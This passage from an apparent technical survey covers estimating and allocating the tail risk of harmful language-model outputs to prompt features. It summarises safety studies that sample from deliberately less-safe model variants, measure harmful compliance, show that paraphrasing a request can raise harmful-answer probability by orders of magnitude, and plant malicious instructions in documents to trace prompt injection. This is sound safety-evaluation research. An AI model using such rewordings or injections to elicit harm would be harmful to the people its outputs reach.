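Here $s_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s amount within the tail, $a_i$ is its true ES share, and $m_i$ is its VaR share, which is the average amount at the edge of the tail. The first term is the usual error of an average of $k$ numbers. The second arises because the number of outputs above the true VaR varies from sample to sample, with a variance of $k\alpha$. The estimator always keeps $k$ outputs, so it drops the mildest ones when more than $k$ exceed the true VaR and adds outputs from just below it when fewer do. Each surplus or missing output shifts the sum by $a_i-m_i$.

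For the total ES of scores with an exponential tail, the second term is almost equal to the first, so an analyst who treats the worst ten outputs as an ordinary sample understates the standard error by nearly 30%.

Suppose feature *a* occurs in 40% of the true tail and feature *b* in 20%, never together, and each adds 50. Suppose also that these proportions are the same at every level of severity within the tail, so the second term is zero. The true shares are then 20 and 10. With ten tail outputs, the standard errors are 7.7 and 6.3, and in 26% of samples the estimated share of *a* is no larger than that of *b*, although its true share is twice as large. With 100 tail outputs, which require a sample of 100,000, this happens in about 0.5% of samples.

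The next table gives the sample size needed for a standard error of 10% of the share, under the same assumptions.

| Feature's frequency in the tail | Tail outputs | All outputs, 99% level | All outputs, 99.9% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 20% | 400 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| 10% | 900 | 90,000 | 900,000 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 190,000 | 1,900,000 |

Small samples can also make the estimated error too low. A feature that occurs in 5% of the true tail is absent from all ten tail outputs in 60% of samples. Its estimated share and estimated standard error are then both 0.

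The estimates are also biased. If we draw 1,000 prompts at random from a large population with the proportions of Example A, the number with the odd phrasing averages ten but varies. If there are only seven, three much milder outputs fill the rest of the tail, and if there are 13, three fall outside it. The estimated ES shares at the 99% level therefore average 43.8 for the phrasing and 1.2 for the rude tone, instead of 50 and 1. A sample's ES never exceeds the population's on average, because ES is a concave function of the distribution. With 100,000 prompts, the phrasing's average share rises to 49.4.

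For outputs that tie at the edge of the tail, Mohammed and Furman (2026), in *A tale of two allocations*, use a fractional weight. Each output that scores exactly VaR counts with the weight

$$\theta=\frac{P(X\le \mathrm{VaR})-\alpha}{P(X=\mathrm{VaR})} .$$

If four of 10,000 outputs score 10 and another 36 score 9, the worst ten consist of the four 10s and six of the 9s. The analyst gives each of the 36 a weight of 1/6 instead of choosing six arbitrarily. This also makes the estimate less noisy, because it draws on 40 outputs instead of ten.

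A single extreme output can dominate an ES share even in a fairly large tail. If nine tail outputs each score 100, all because of feature *a*, and the tenth scores 9,100 because of feature *b*, then *b* receives 91% of ES. Mohammed and Furman compare this allocation with an alternative that averages each feature's fraction of every tail output, which gives *b* 10%. They show that the two figures differ by the covariance, within the tail, between an output's severity and the feature's fraction of it, divided by ES. The alternative doesn't allocate ES, but a large gap between the two figures is a sign that a few outputs may determine the allocation.

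### Why VaR shares need smoothing

Because only one output in a sample of continuous scores sits exactly at VaR, Tasche estimates VaR shares by averaging over all outputs, with weights that decline with distance from VaR:

$$\hat m_i=\frac{\sum_j X_{i,j}\;\varphi\big((\mathrm{VaR}-X_j)/b\big)}{\sum_j \varphi\big((\mathrm{VaR}-X_j)/b\big)} .$$

The kernel $\varphi$ is a bell-shaped curve, and the bandwidth $b$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance from VaR. A wider bandwidth averages more outputs, but some may differ from those at VaR. Tasche suggests a standard rule of thumb, $b=0.9\min(\sigma,R/1.34)\,N^{-1/5}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $R$ is the distance between their quartiles. With this bandwidth, only about ten of 10,000 normally distributed scores lie within $b$ of VaR at the 99.9% level, about as many as lie in the tail.

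The kernel estimate also improves more slowly. With this bandwidth, halving its error takes about 5.7 times as many outputs, compared with four times as many for an ES share. The smoothed shares don't sum exactly to VaR, although in Tasche's experience the difference tends to be small.

Estimated Euler shares of both ES and VaR are unstable in small samples. Tasche cites a 2002 study by Yamai and Yoshiba that found them very volatile. Estimating the ES shares avoids the bandwidth problem but still relies on few observations.

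Under stronger assumptions, the estimate can also use outputs outside the tail. *Fair Estimation of Capital Risk Allocation* (2019) assumes that the parts are jointly normal and regresses each part on the total. The share of part $i$ is $\hat\mu_i+\hat\beta_i(\widehat{\mathrm{ES}}-\hat\mu)$, where $\hat\mu_i$ is the part's mean, $\hat\mu$ is the total's mean and $\hat\beta_i$ is the slope. This uses all 10,000 outputs to estimate the slope. But severity scores with rare spikes are far from normal. In Example A, the formula gives the rude tone 2.9 instead of 1, even with the exact means, slope and ES.

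### Importance sampling

Instead of drawing more outputs, an analyst can draw bad ones more often and correct for it. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an output under the real model and $q(x)$ its probability under a different sampler. For any quantity $f$,

$$E_p[f(x)]=E_q\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\right],$$

provided that $q$ can produce every output for which $p(x)f(x)$ is not zero. The ratio $w=p/q$ is the output's weight. If the sampler makes an output 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts for a thousandth.

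If a harmful event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a plain sample of 1,000 outputs will probably contain no harmful outputs. If a sampler raises the probability to 1 in 4 and makes every harmful output more likely by the same factor, about 250 of the 1,000 outputs are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.0004. The estimated probability is $250\times0.0004/1{,}000=0.0001$, with a standard error of about 5.5% of that. Plain sampling would need about 3.3 million outputs to be as accurate.

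The gain depends on the equal factor. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), the squared relative error of $N$ weighted samples splits into two parts:

$$\frac1N\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

The first part shrinks as $r$, the event's probability under the sampler, rises. In the second, $\chi^2$ measures how far the sampler distorts the relative probabilities of the harmful outputs.

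Suppose the event can happen by route A, with probability 0.00006, or by route B, with probability 0.00004. The sampler raises A's probability to 0.25 but lowers B's to one in a million. In about 999 of every 1,000 runs of 1,000 samples, route B never appears. The estimate is then about 0.00006, which is 40% too low, yet the standard error calculated from the observed weights is only 5.5% of the estimate. In the remaining run, a single output from route B has a weight of 40 and raises the estimate to about 400 times the true probability. The average over all runs is still correct, but the true standard error is nearly 13 times the probability itself. Yang and colleagues stress that the weights in a sample cannot be used to detect a route that the sample missed.

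Expected shortfall (ES) shares use the same weights. The analyst sorts the outputs from worst to mildest, takes them in order until their weights sum to $N(1-\alpha)$, and computes the weighted average of each feature's amount over those outputs. Missing a route distorts these shares more than it distorts a probability estimate. If feature *a* causes route A and feature *b* causes route B, with equal severity, the true shares are 60% for *a* and 40% for *b*, but the usual run misses route B and gives *b* nothing.

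### Why Shapley shares cost more

The Shapley allocation of ES needs a new tail for every coalition, so each coalition value has its own sampling error.

Much of this error cancels if the analyst uses the same prompts for every coalition. In samples of 1,000 prompts from the Example A population, the ES of the odd phrasing alone and the ES of both features each have a standard deviation of almost 9, mainly because the number of odd phrasings varies between samples. The Shapley formula uses the difference between these two ES values, and its true value is 1. The estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 0.4 when both coalitions use the same prompts. Separate prompts raise it to about 12, which is enough to hide the effect of the rude tone.

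An importance sampler makes this cancellation hard to keep. In the earlier variant of Example A, the rude tone and the odd phrasing never occur together, so the Shapley shares are 1 and 49. A sampler designed for the full model's tail would draw almost only prompts with the odd phrasing. In that sample, the tone alone appears to have an ES of 0 instead of 2, and the shares become 0 and 50. The analyst would then have computed the Euler allocation instead of the Shapley one, with no visible sign of the error.

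A separate sampler for each coalition would find every coalition's tail, but the coalitions would no longer share prompts. A compromise is to pool outputs from several samplers and weight each output using its probability under the whole mixture. This still requires finding samplers that together cover every coalition.

When features interact, larger samples also widen the gap in model runs between the two Shapley methods compared earlier. Getting 100 outputs in the tail at the 99.9% level takes 100,000 prompts. With 20 features and 100 random orders, Chen's method then needs about 200 million runs, while averaging Shapley terms over the full model's tail needs about 300,000. This difference is a strong practical reason to prefer the tail average, although that method can't show which output would be worst after a feature is removed.

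### Rare outputs from small language models

A harmful output can be rare because few prompts trigger it, or because the model produces it only occasionally in response to the same prompt. Researchers have studied both cases, mostly by estimating a probability.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) drew random prompts from eight artificial distributions and estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) would be a particular one. Their transformers had one, two or four layers. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, based on 4.3 billion samples, and gave each estimator only 65,536 model calls.

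Two of the four estimators used importance sampling over prompts. The other two fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extrapolated into its tail. Importance sampling did best, and the simpler extrapolation method barely beat a constant guess. The importance sampler that treated positions in a prompt as independent did better on the smaller models, while the one that allowed for interactions between positions did better on the larger ones, probably because interactions matter more there.

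Wu and Hilton measured error by $p/\hat p-\ln(p/\hat p)-1$, where $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate. The error is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, and zeros were common, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They propose an error measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

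That choice affects which method performs best. Parulekar and Liu's estimator breaks the rare event into a series of less rare ones and multiplies their conditional probabilities. When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, it beat the better of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more, Wu and Hilton's method can do better because it tends to overestimate. That bias can be useful in a safety margin, but it can't make an allocation more cautious, because raising one feature's proportion lowers another's.

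### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often a model answers a fixed prompt harmfully. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful response when the model always chose its most likely next token, and the share that got at least one in 10,000 samples.

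| Model | Most likely tokens | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues avoided such large samples by drawing answers from a modified, less safe version of each model and reweighting them. This method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Computing the weights requires each answer's probability under both models, and building the less safe version requires access to the original model's internals.

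The reference values are weak at that level. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers contains one harmful answer on average, and a single hit is compatible with a probability from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no hits in the reference sample. The evidence is therefore better for probabilities near 1 in 1,000, where ten hits in 10,000 answers give a range from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

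They also had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to break the safeguards. Some paraphrases changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A sample with only one wording per request will miss this variation.

Yang and colleagues tested rarer events, with probabilities down to one in a billion. For the rarest, plain sampling would need about 100 billion outputs to reach a relative error of 10%. To avoid this, they chose events such as the appearance of a given token, whose probability they could calculate by averaging the model's next-token probabilities. This gave reference values with errors of about 1% even for the rarest events. Their modified sampling models covered more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with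 about 2.6 billion.

For single-token events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, after accounting for training the sampler. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were on average within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. That accuracy is impressive for such small probabilities but much too coarse for dividing ES among features.

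Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, extrapolate instead of reweighting. They take a series of models running from a less safe variant to the original, Qwen 3 4B, and measure how often the models comply with a harmful request. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly along the series, so they fit a line where compliance is common enough to measure and extend it to the original model.

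Their test used prompts from a set of 200 harmful requests that got no compliant answer in 100 tries, and the task was to predict which would get at least one in 100,000 tries. The method sorted the prompts as well as plain sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers, and better than importance sampling. So it can rank prompts by risk, but sorting accuracy doesn't measure how close the estimated probabilities are to the true ones.

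### The distribution of a continuous score

Most of this work measures only whether an event happens, but ES also depends on how bad it is. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what ES requires by estimating the whole distribution of a continuous score. The score is the reading difficulty of completions of one prompt by TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. Hard-to-read text counts as a failure for such a model, so the score serves as a harmless stand-in for severity.

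The sampler in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* repeatedly cuts off a completion at a random point, rewrites the rest, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours extreme scores. It runs with several strengths of this preference, and a reweighting step combines all the completions into one estimate of the original distribution. The sampler's roughly 8 million completions included scores far beyond those in 4.1 million plain samples, which took a similar amount of computation in total. According to the paper's lay summary, the rarest had a probability of one in a hundred trillion.

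Some of the hardest texts to read were long repetitions of a single syllable, even though the model assigned them a high probability. Someone who had seen only ordinary outputs would be unlikely to list repetition as a feature to examine.

Dorman and colleagues checked their tail estimates by comparing the full runs with half-length runs. Some of the extreme estimates changed by almost their full value, so they judged these results likely to be right only in order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues later tested the method on events with known probabilities, and it never reached events rarer than about one in 100,000.

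### Forecasting the worst prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small test set to forecast how a model will behave on many more prompts. Each prompt has a probability $p$ of producing the harmful behaviour. The paper forecasts the value of $p$ that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which approximates the highest $p$ among $n$ prompts. If $p$ is the severity score, this value is its VaR at $1-1/n$.

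The method converts each probability to $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$ and fits a straight line to the ten highest values of $\psi$ against the logarithm of their rarity. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts such a line under fairly general conditions. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a $\psi$ of −2 (a probability of 0.06%) and the worst in 1,000 has a $\psi$ of −1.5 (1.1%). Each tenfold increase in prompts then adds 0.5 to $\psi$, so the forecast for the worst in 100,000 is −0.5 (19%).

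Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, with requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst value among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some errors were very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the values of $\psi$ had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

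These tests mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The forecast fails if deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast for Qwen3-0.6B from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050 prompts. They then fine-tuned models to make the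 forecasts more accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main test settings.

### From a probability to a share

ES follows directly from a probability only if severity is 0 or 1. In that case, an event with probability $\mu$ below $1-\alpha$ has an ES of $\mu/(1-\alpha)$. At the 99.9% level, an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has an ES of 0.1, and overestimating that probability tenfold gives an estimated ES of 1.

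Accurate shares require accurate relative probabilities for the different routes to the harm. If an estimator overstates the probability of every route by a factor of ten, the shares don't change, but if it overstates only one of two equally likely routes by that factor, a 50/50 split becomes 91/9. A test that compares only total probabilities can't distinguish these two kinds of error, so good results on it don't show that a method would get the shares right.

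None of these studies estimates shares of ES, but some of their samples could be used to do so. Angell and colleagues' judge gave each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. An ES could be estimated from the same weighted answers by keeping the five scores and splitting ties by weight. Estimating the shares would also require an amount for each feature of each prompt, and enough different harmful answers to make the averages stable.

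## How could a language model's tail risk be allocated to features of its prompts?

No published study appears to divide the ES of a language model's severity scores, or any other tail measure of them, among features of its prompts. The closest work, *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), divides ES among kinds of harm instead. It tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, and three language models judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. An answer's severity is the sum of four terms, one for each kind of harm. Each kind's share of ES is the average of its term over the worst 5% of prompts, which is the Euler allocation.

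Bias had the largest tail share in eight of the 11 models, and unreliable information in the other three. But unreliable information had the highest average score over all prompts for every model. The tail seems to differ from the average, though part of the difference may come from the scale, because the averages use a 0-to-1 scale and the tail shares use its logarithm.

These shares describe what is wrong with the worst answers but don't show which prompts lead to them. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), which studies models by sampling the same task many times, lists tail-risk analysis as future work. An allocation to prompt features has to be built from existing parts, and the design below is untested as a whole.

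### Choosing the features

An ES share is an average over many outputs, so a feature has to mean the same thing in all of them. The third word of a prompt, unlike the floor area of a house, doesn't meet this requirement because it has no consistent meaning from one prompt to the next.

| Feature | How to remove it | Comparable across prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Word or token | delete it or substitute a neutral word | only after grouping, such as all insults |
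| Passage | leave it out | only if passages have fixed roles, such as system prompt or attached document |
| Labelled attribute, such as language, topic or length | rewrite the prompt, or compare it with other prompts | yes |

Explaining each output token separately requires one attribution for every pair of input and output tokens. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post on applying Shapley values to prompts, uses a question of eight tokens, so a six-token answer would require 48 attributions. With a severity score, which reduces the whole answer to one number, each input token needs only one attribution.

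Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, attribute a model's answer to the content words in its prompt, such as nouns and verbs. Their method, ConceptX, removes or replaces random subsets of these words. A word scores highly if the model's answers are closer to its original answer when the word is present. They tested the method on 1,113 attack prompts by removing the top-scoring word from each and counting the unsafe answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct.

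| Word removed | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Random word | 38.3% |
| Top word according to TokenSHAP, a method that scores every token | 31.2% |
| Top word according to ConceptX | 24.2% |
| Word picked by GPT-4o mini | 23.3% |

Removing ConceptX's top word lowered the average harm score from 2.51 to 1.92 on a scale from 1 to 5. The method finds words that matter, but asking GPT-4o mini worked slightly better, and removing a random word achieved more than a third of the reduction. ConceptX also measures similarity to the original answer rather than harm, so an allocation of ES would need to use the severity score instead.

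In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) planted malicious instructions in documents averaging more than 10,000 words, split the documents into 100-word passages, and tried to find the passages that had caused a wrong answer. A coalition's value is the probability of that answer when the model sees only the passages in the coalition. TracLLM scores a few large groups of passages, keeps the highest-scoring groups, halves them, and repeats until only single passages remain.

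On one set of questions, 94% of the passages that TracLLM picked were malicious, compared with 68% for ordinary Shapley sampling with a similar amount of computation. Choosing passages by the effect of removing each one gave 17%. Each document contained the malicious instruction five times and one copy could be enough to cause the harm, so removing a single copy often changed little. Testing each passage on its own also gave 94%, in about 4 seconds instead of 404. This works when one passage can cause the harm alone, but it would give the odd phrasing in Example B no credit.

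TracLLM improves its search by averaging only about the largest 20% of a passage's marginal contributions. This step is unrelated to the tail of the outputs. An ES allocation would have to leave it out because it stops the scores from adding up to a total.

Labelled attributes are the easiest features to compare across prompts but the hardest to remove. An analyst can translate a French prompt into English, but replacing the topic of a request about explosives makes it a different request. Shortening a long prompt removes content as well as length. For such labels, it may be better to allocate risk without removing anything. If every prompt has exactly one topic, severity can be written as a sum with one term per topic. Each term equals the severity score for prompts on that topic and 0 for all others. A topic's Euler share is then the average of its term over the tail. These shares show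 which topics the worst outputs come from, but not what would happen if a prompt's topic were changed.

If removing a feature means rewriting the prompt, the new wording can itself change the severity of the output, as Angell and colleagues found when they tested paraphrases. An analyst therefore also needs rewordings that keep the feature, to separate its effect from that of the new wording.

### The severity score

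Many safety tests record only whether an answer is harmful. With a severity of 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, ES is the probability of harm, $p$, divided by the share of outputs in the tail, $s$, until harmful answers fill the whole tail:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\min\left(\frac{p}{s},\,1\right).$$

Below the cap, ES is the mean divided by $s$. If this holds for every coalition, the Shapley shares of ES are proportional to those of the mean, so ES adds nothing to the allocation.

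Once ES reaches its cap of 1, it contains less information than the mean. Suppose one feature makes 2% of answers harmful, another makes 6% harmful, and they never occur together. ES over the worst 1% of answers is 1 whether the calculation includes either feature alone or both, so each has a Shapley share of ½, although the second causes three times as many harmful answers. Tail-averaged SHAP does better here because it averages over harmful answers. But if tied answers count equally, its proportions are the same at every tail level, so an analyst could skip ES and average the SHAP values of the harmful answers.

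A tail attribution therefore requires graded severity, and a nonlinear change of scale can change the shares, as in Example B. Abhishek and colleagues convert a score $h$ between 0 and 1 to $-\ln(1-h)$. Suppose the tail consists of two answers, one scoring 0.90 because of feature *a* and the other 0.99 because of feature *b*. On the original scale, *a* receives 48% of ES and *b* receives 52%. On the logarithmic scale, the answers score 2.3 and 4.6, so the shares become 33% and 67%.

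The logarithmic scale separates bad models better. The ES of gpt-oss-120b is 0.994 and that of Llama 3.1 405B is 0.998 on the 0-to-1 scale, but they are 5.3 and 8.4 on the logarithmic scale. However, the highest logarithmic scores depend on the small constant that Abhishek and colleagues add to $1-h$ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. They add one millionth, so a score of exactly 1 on one kind of harm becomes 13.8. Adding one thousandth would make it 6.9. The tail contains only about 45 prompts, so a few scores of exactly 1 could noticeably change the shares.

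Abhishek and colleagues treat mainly the order of their scores as meaningful. The order is enough to identify the answers in the tail, but averaging over the tail also requires meaningful distances between scores. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with automatic toxicity scores. A score of 0.85 might be unacceptable in a workplace conversation but acceptable in historical research.

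A severity score is easier to defend if it has a natural unit. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) counts the tokens in an answer, since runaway answers waste computing resources. For other harms, raters could say how many mild incidents they consider as bad as one severe incident. If neither is available, the analyst should at least report the shares under two severity scales.

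The judges also affect which answers enter the tail. In *SHARP*, removing any one of the three judges barely changed the ranking of the models, but the judges agreed only moderately on individual prompts, with average rank correlations between pairs of judges from 0.46 to 0.70. An allocation to prompt features depends on which prompts are judged worst, so it can change with the judges even when the model ranking is stable.

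### Prompts vary, and so do answers

A language model's severity score is random because both the prompt and the model's sampled answer vary. ES can therefore mean at least three things.

Suppose 10% of prompts are in French and always get an answer with a severity of 20. The other 90% are in English. Of the answers to each English prompt, 5% have a severity of 100 and the rest have a severity of 0. The tail is the worst 10% of all answers.

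| ES of | Total | French part | English part |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers pooled | 56 | 11 | 45 |
| Each prompt's average severity | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Each prompt's own answers, averaged over prompts | 47 | 2 | 45 |

In the first row, 4.5% of all answers score 100, and French answers fill the remaining 5.5 percentage points of the 10% tail. In the second row, every French prompt averages 20 and every English prompt averages 5, so the worst 10% of prompts are the French ones. In the third row, the worst 10% of answers to an English prompt average 50, and the French prompts still score 20. French prompts therefore account for 20%, 100% and 4% of ES in the three rows, although the model and the scores are the same.

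Pooled ES is never lower than either of the others, because averaging a prompt's answers hides its rare bad ones, and taking the worst 10% of answers to every prompt puts mild answers in the tail. Pooled ES suits a developer who wants to know how bad the worst answers are across all users. The ES of prompt averages identifies prompts that reliably get bad answers. The third measure shows how bad an unlucky answer to a typical prompt can be, which matters if users can ask again until they get the answer they want.

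The distinction also makes yes-or-no labels more useful. One model could answer 10 of 1,000 prompts harmfully 10% of the time, while another answers all 1,000 harmfully 0.1% of the time. Both models have a mean harm rate of 0.1% and a pooled ES of 0.1 over the worst 1%. But if a prompt's severity is its probability of a harmful answer, ES is 10% for the first model and 0.1% for the second. Estimating those probabilities takes many answers per prompt, whereas pooled ES needs only one. With a single answer per prompt, as in *SHARP*, an analyst cannot tell whether a harmful answer came from a prompt that often produces harm or one that rarely does.

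Some studies, such as those by Eshra and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, avoid the problem by always choosing the model's most likely next token, which makes their results easier to reproduce. In the example, however, the English prompts would then probably always score 0, and the most severe answers would disappear. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) require the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to match the one used in deployment.

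Averaging over repeated runs can also change the quantity being allocated. *Shapley in Context* (2026) has a language model rate the risks described in a text from 0 to 10 and treats the text under each heading as one feature. It averages the Shapley values over 30 runs, which gives the Shapley allocation of the average rating because Shapley values are linear in the coalition values. ES is not linear in the scores, so averaging each prompt's scores over 30 runs before computing ES would give the quantity in the second row of the table instead of the first.

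The answer layer also limits the share of ES that prompt features can explain. In the pooled tail of the example, the prompts' average severities, 20 and 5, account for only 13.25 of the 56 points. The other 42.75 points, or 76%, come from English prompts that happened to get a bad answer. An allocation that divides all 56 points among prompt features would hide this, so the part due to sampling should have its own line, much like the residual in Chen's stock examples.

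### Which prompts count

A tail also depends on where the prompts come from. Suppose feature *a* occurs in 0.8% of test prompts and feature *b* in 0.2%, never together, and each adds 50. Over the worst 1%, their shares are 40 and 10. If the frequencies are reversed in real use, the shares become 10 and 40. Test sets written to provoke failures are especially likely to distort an allocation in this way, because the people who write them choose how often each kind of attack appears.

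If the true frequencies are known, the analyst can correct for this with the same kind of weights as in importance sampling, here 0.25 for *a* and 4 for *b*. Zollo and colleagues used a classifier to estimate such weights when predicting a chatbot's toxicity on deliberately hostile prompts. The upper bound on median toxicity computed from ordinary conversations was 0.00078, which was below the actual value of 0.00083. The corrected bound was above the actual value, but at 0.0154 it was almost 19 times as large. ES is also much harder to estimate than the median, and weighting cannot correct for a kind of prompt that the test lacks.

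Conversations from real use are a better starting point. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next answer. Outsiders rarely have such data. OpenAI has also compared its production data with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, using 19 categories of misbehaviour. It is concerned that older public conversations may miss failures that occur in current use, or show them at different rates.

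Eshra and colleagues instead construct an artificial distribution of prompts by drawing random numbers and using a second model to convert them into strings of tokens. Every prompt then has a well-defined probability, and the method can estimate the probability of very long answers from as few as 200 evaluations. However, the estimates vary considerably with the second model used, and Eshra and colleagues say that the estimates do not describe how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. Shares of tail risk based on such prompts would have the same limitation, and random numbers are not features that a developer could recognise in a user's prompt.

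### Controlling the tail without dividing it

Researchers have done more to limit the tail risk of language models than to explain it. Prompt Risk Control compares system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a user's message. For each one, it computes an upper bound that holds with a chosen probability on VaR, ES or another risk measure, and it rejects any prompt whose bound is too high.

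In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts for the model Flan-T5-XXL on 3,500 user messages. They tested, with 95% confidence, whether 92.5% of the answers under each prompt would have a toxicity of at most 0.05. The prompt with the most helpful answers on average broke this limit on new messages, while the most helpful of the prompts that passed the test stayed within it. This comparison measures the effect of replacing one whole system prompt with another, but not the share of the risk that comes from a particular sentence or from the users' messages.

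Chen, Shen and colleagues leave the prompt unchanged and discard answers whose automatic toxicity score is above a cutoff. They choose the cutoff so that the ES of human ratings stays below a target. In a test on 10,000 prompts with 40 answers each from Llama 2 7B, ES stayed below the target. However, the "human" ratings came from an existing toxicity model, and the automatic scores came from a deliberately biased version of it. The narrowest tail they tested was the worst 10%. The guarantee applies only if future prompts come from the same population.

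*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model on an ES objective with an adjustable tail level, so that a user can later ask for more or less cautious answers. All these methods can reduce ES without identifying the features that contribute to it. An allocation could help a developer decide what to change, and the developer could then use the control methods to test whether the change was enough.

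### A step-by-step procedure

The following design allocates pooled ES because pooled ES describes the worst answers users receive. The design averages Shapley terms over the tail, which takes less computation than the other Shapley method compared earlier.

1. Choose the population of prompts, the temperature, the severity scale and the tail level.
2. Read the worst answers in a small exploratory sample and list candidate features. Discard this sample, so that features chosen because of a coincidence don't receive a share for it.
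3. Draw a new sample of, say, 100,000 prompts. Generate one answer to each, score it, and keep the worst 0.1%. Have people check these 100 answers for mistakes by the automatic judge.
4. For every tail prompt, write versions with each combination of the features removed, and several rewordings of each version. Include rewordings that keep all the features.
5. Generate new answers to the original prompt and to every version, and average their severity. The answer that put the prompt in the tail was partly bad luck, so it must not be used again here.
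6. Compute the Shapley shares for each tail prompt and average them over the tail.

Let $X$ be the severity of the original answer and $g$ the average severity of new answers to the same prompt. Let $g_M$ be the average over rewordings that keep all the features, $g_\varnothing$ the average with all of them removed, and $C_i$ the Shapley share of feature $i$ in the difference between the two. Then

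$$\mathrm{ES}=E\Big[\,g_\varnothing+\sum_i C_i+(g-g_M)+(X-g)\ \Big|\ \text{tail}\Big].$$

In an invented example, prompts can have two features, French and role-play. Average severity over the tail is 4 with neither feature, 9 with French alone, 19 with role-play alone and 34 with both. New answers to the original prompts have an average severity of 42, and the expected shortfall is 60.

| Source | Share of ES |
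|---|---|
| Rest of the prompt | 4 |
| French | 10 |
| Role-play | 20 |
| Exact wording | 8 |
| Chance in sampling the answer | 18 |
| Total | 60 |

French adds 5 if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, for an average of 10. Role-play adds 15 if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, for an average of 20. Together the two features explain half of ES, so a chart that showed only their shares would exaggerate how much the developer could reduce ES by addressing them.

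Five features give 32 combinations. With five rewordings of each combination and 20 answers per rewording, the 100 tail prompts require 320,000 answers in addition to the first 100,000. The rewriting may also fail for the most dangerous prompts. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 for their paraphrases because it refused less often than comparable models, but it still refused four requests related to biosecurity.

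To estimate the uncertainty of the shares, the analyst can resample whole prompts, together with all their rewordings and answers, and repeat the calculation, including the selection of the tail. Treating 20 answers to one prompt as 20 independent prompts would make the shares look much more precise than they are. The analyst can also add a feature that should have no effect, such as a polite closing sentence, as a control. If it receives a large share, the rewordings are probably flawed or the samples too few.

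The results should include the general details needed to reproduce any tail allocation, as well as several that are specific to language models:

- the source and date of the prompts, and any weights used to match real use
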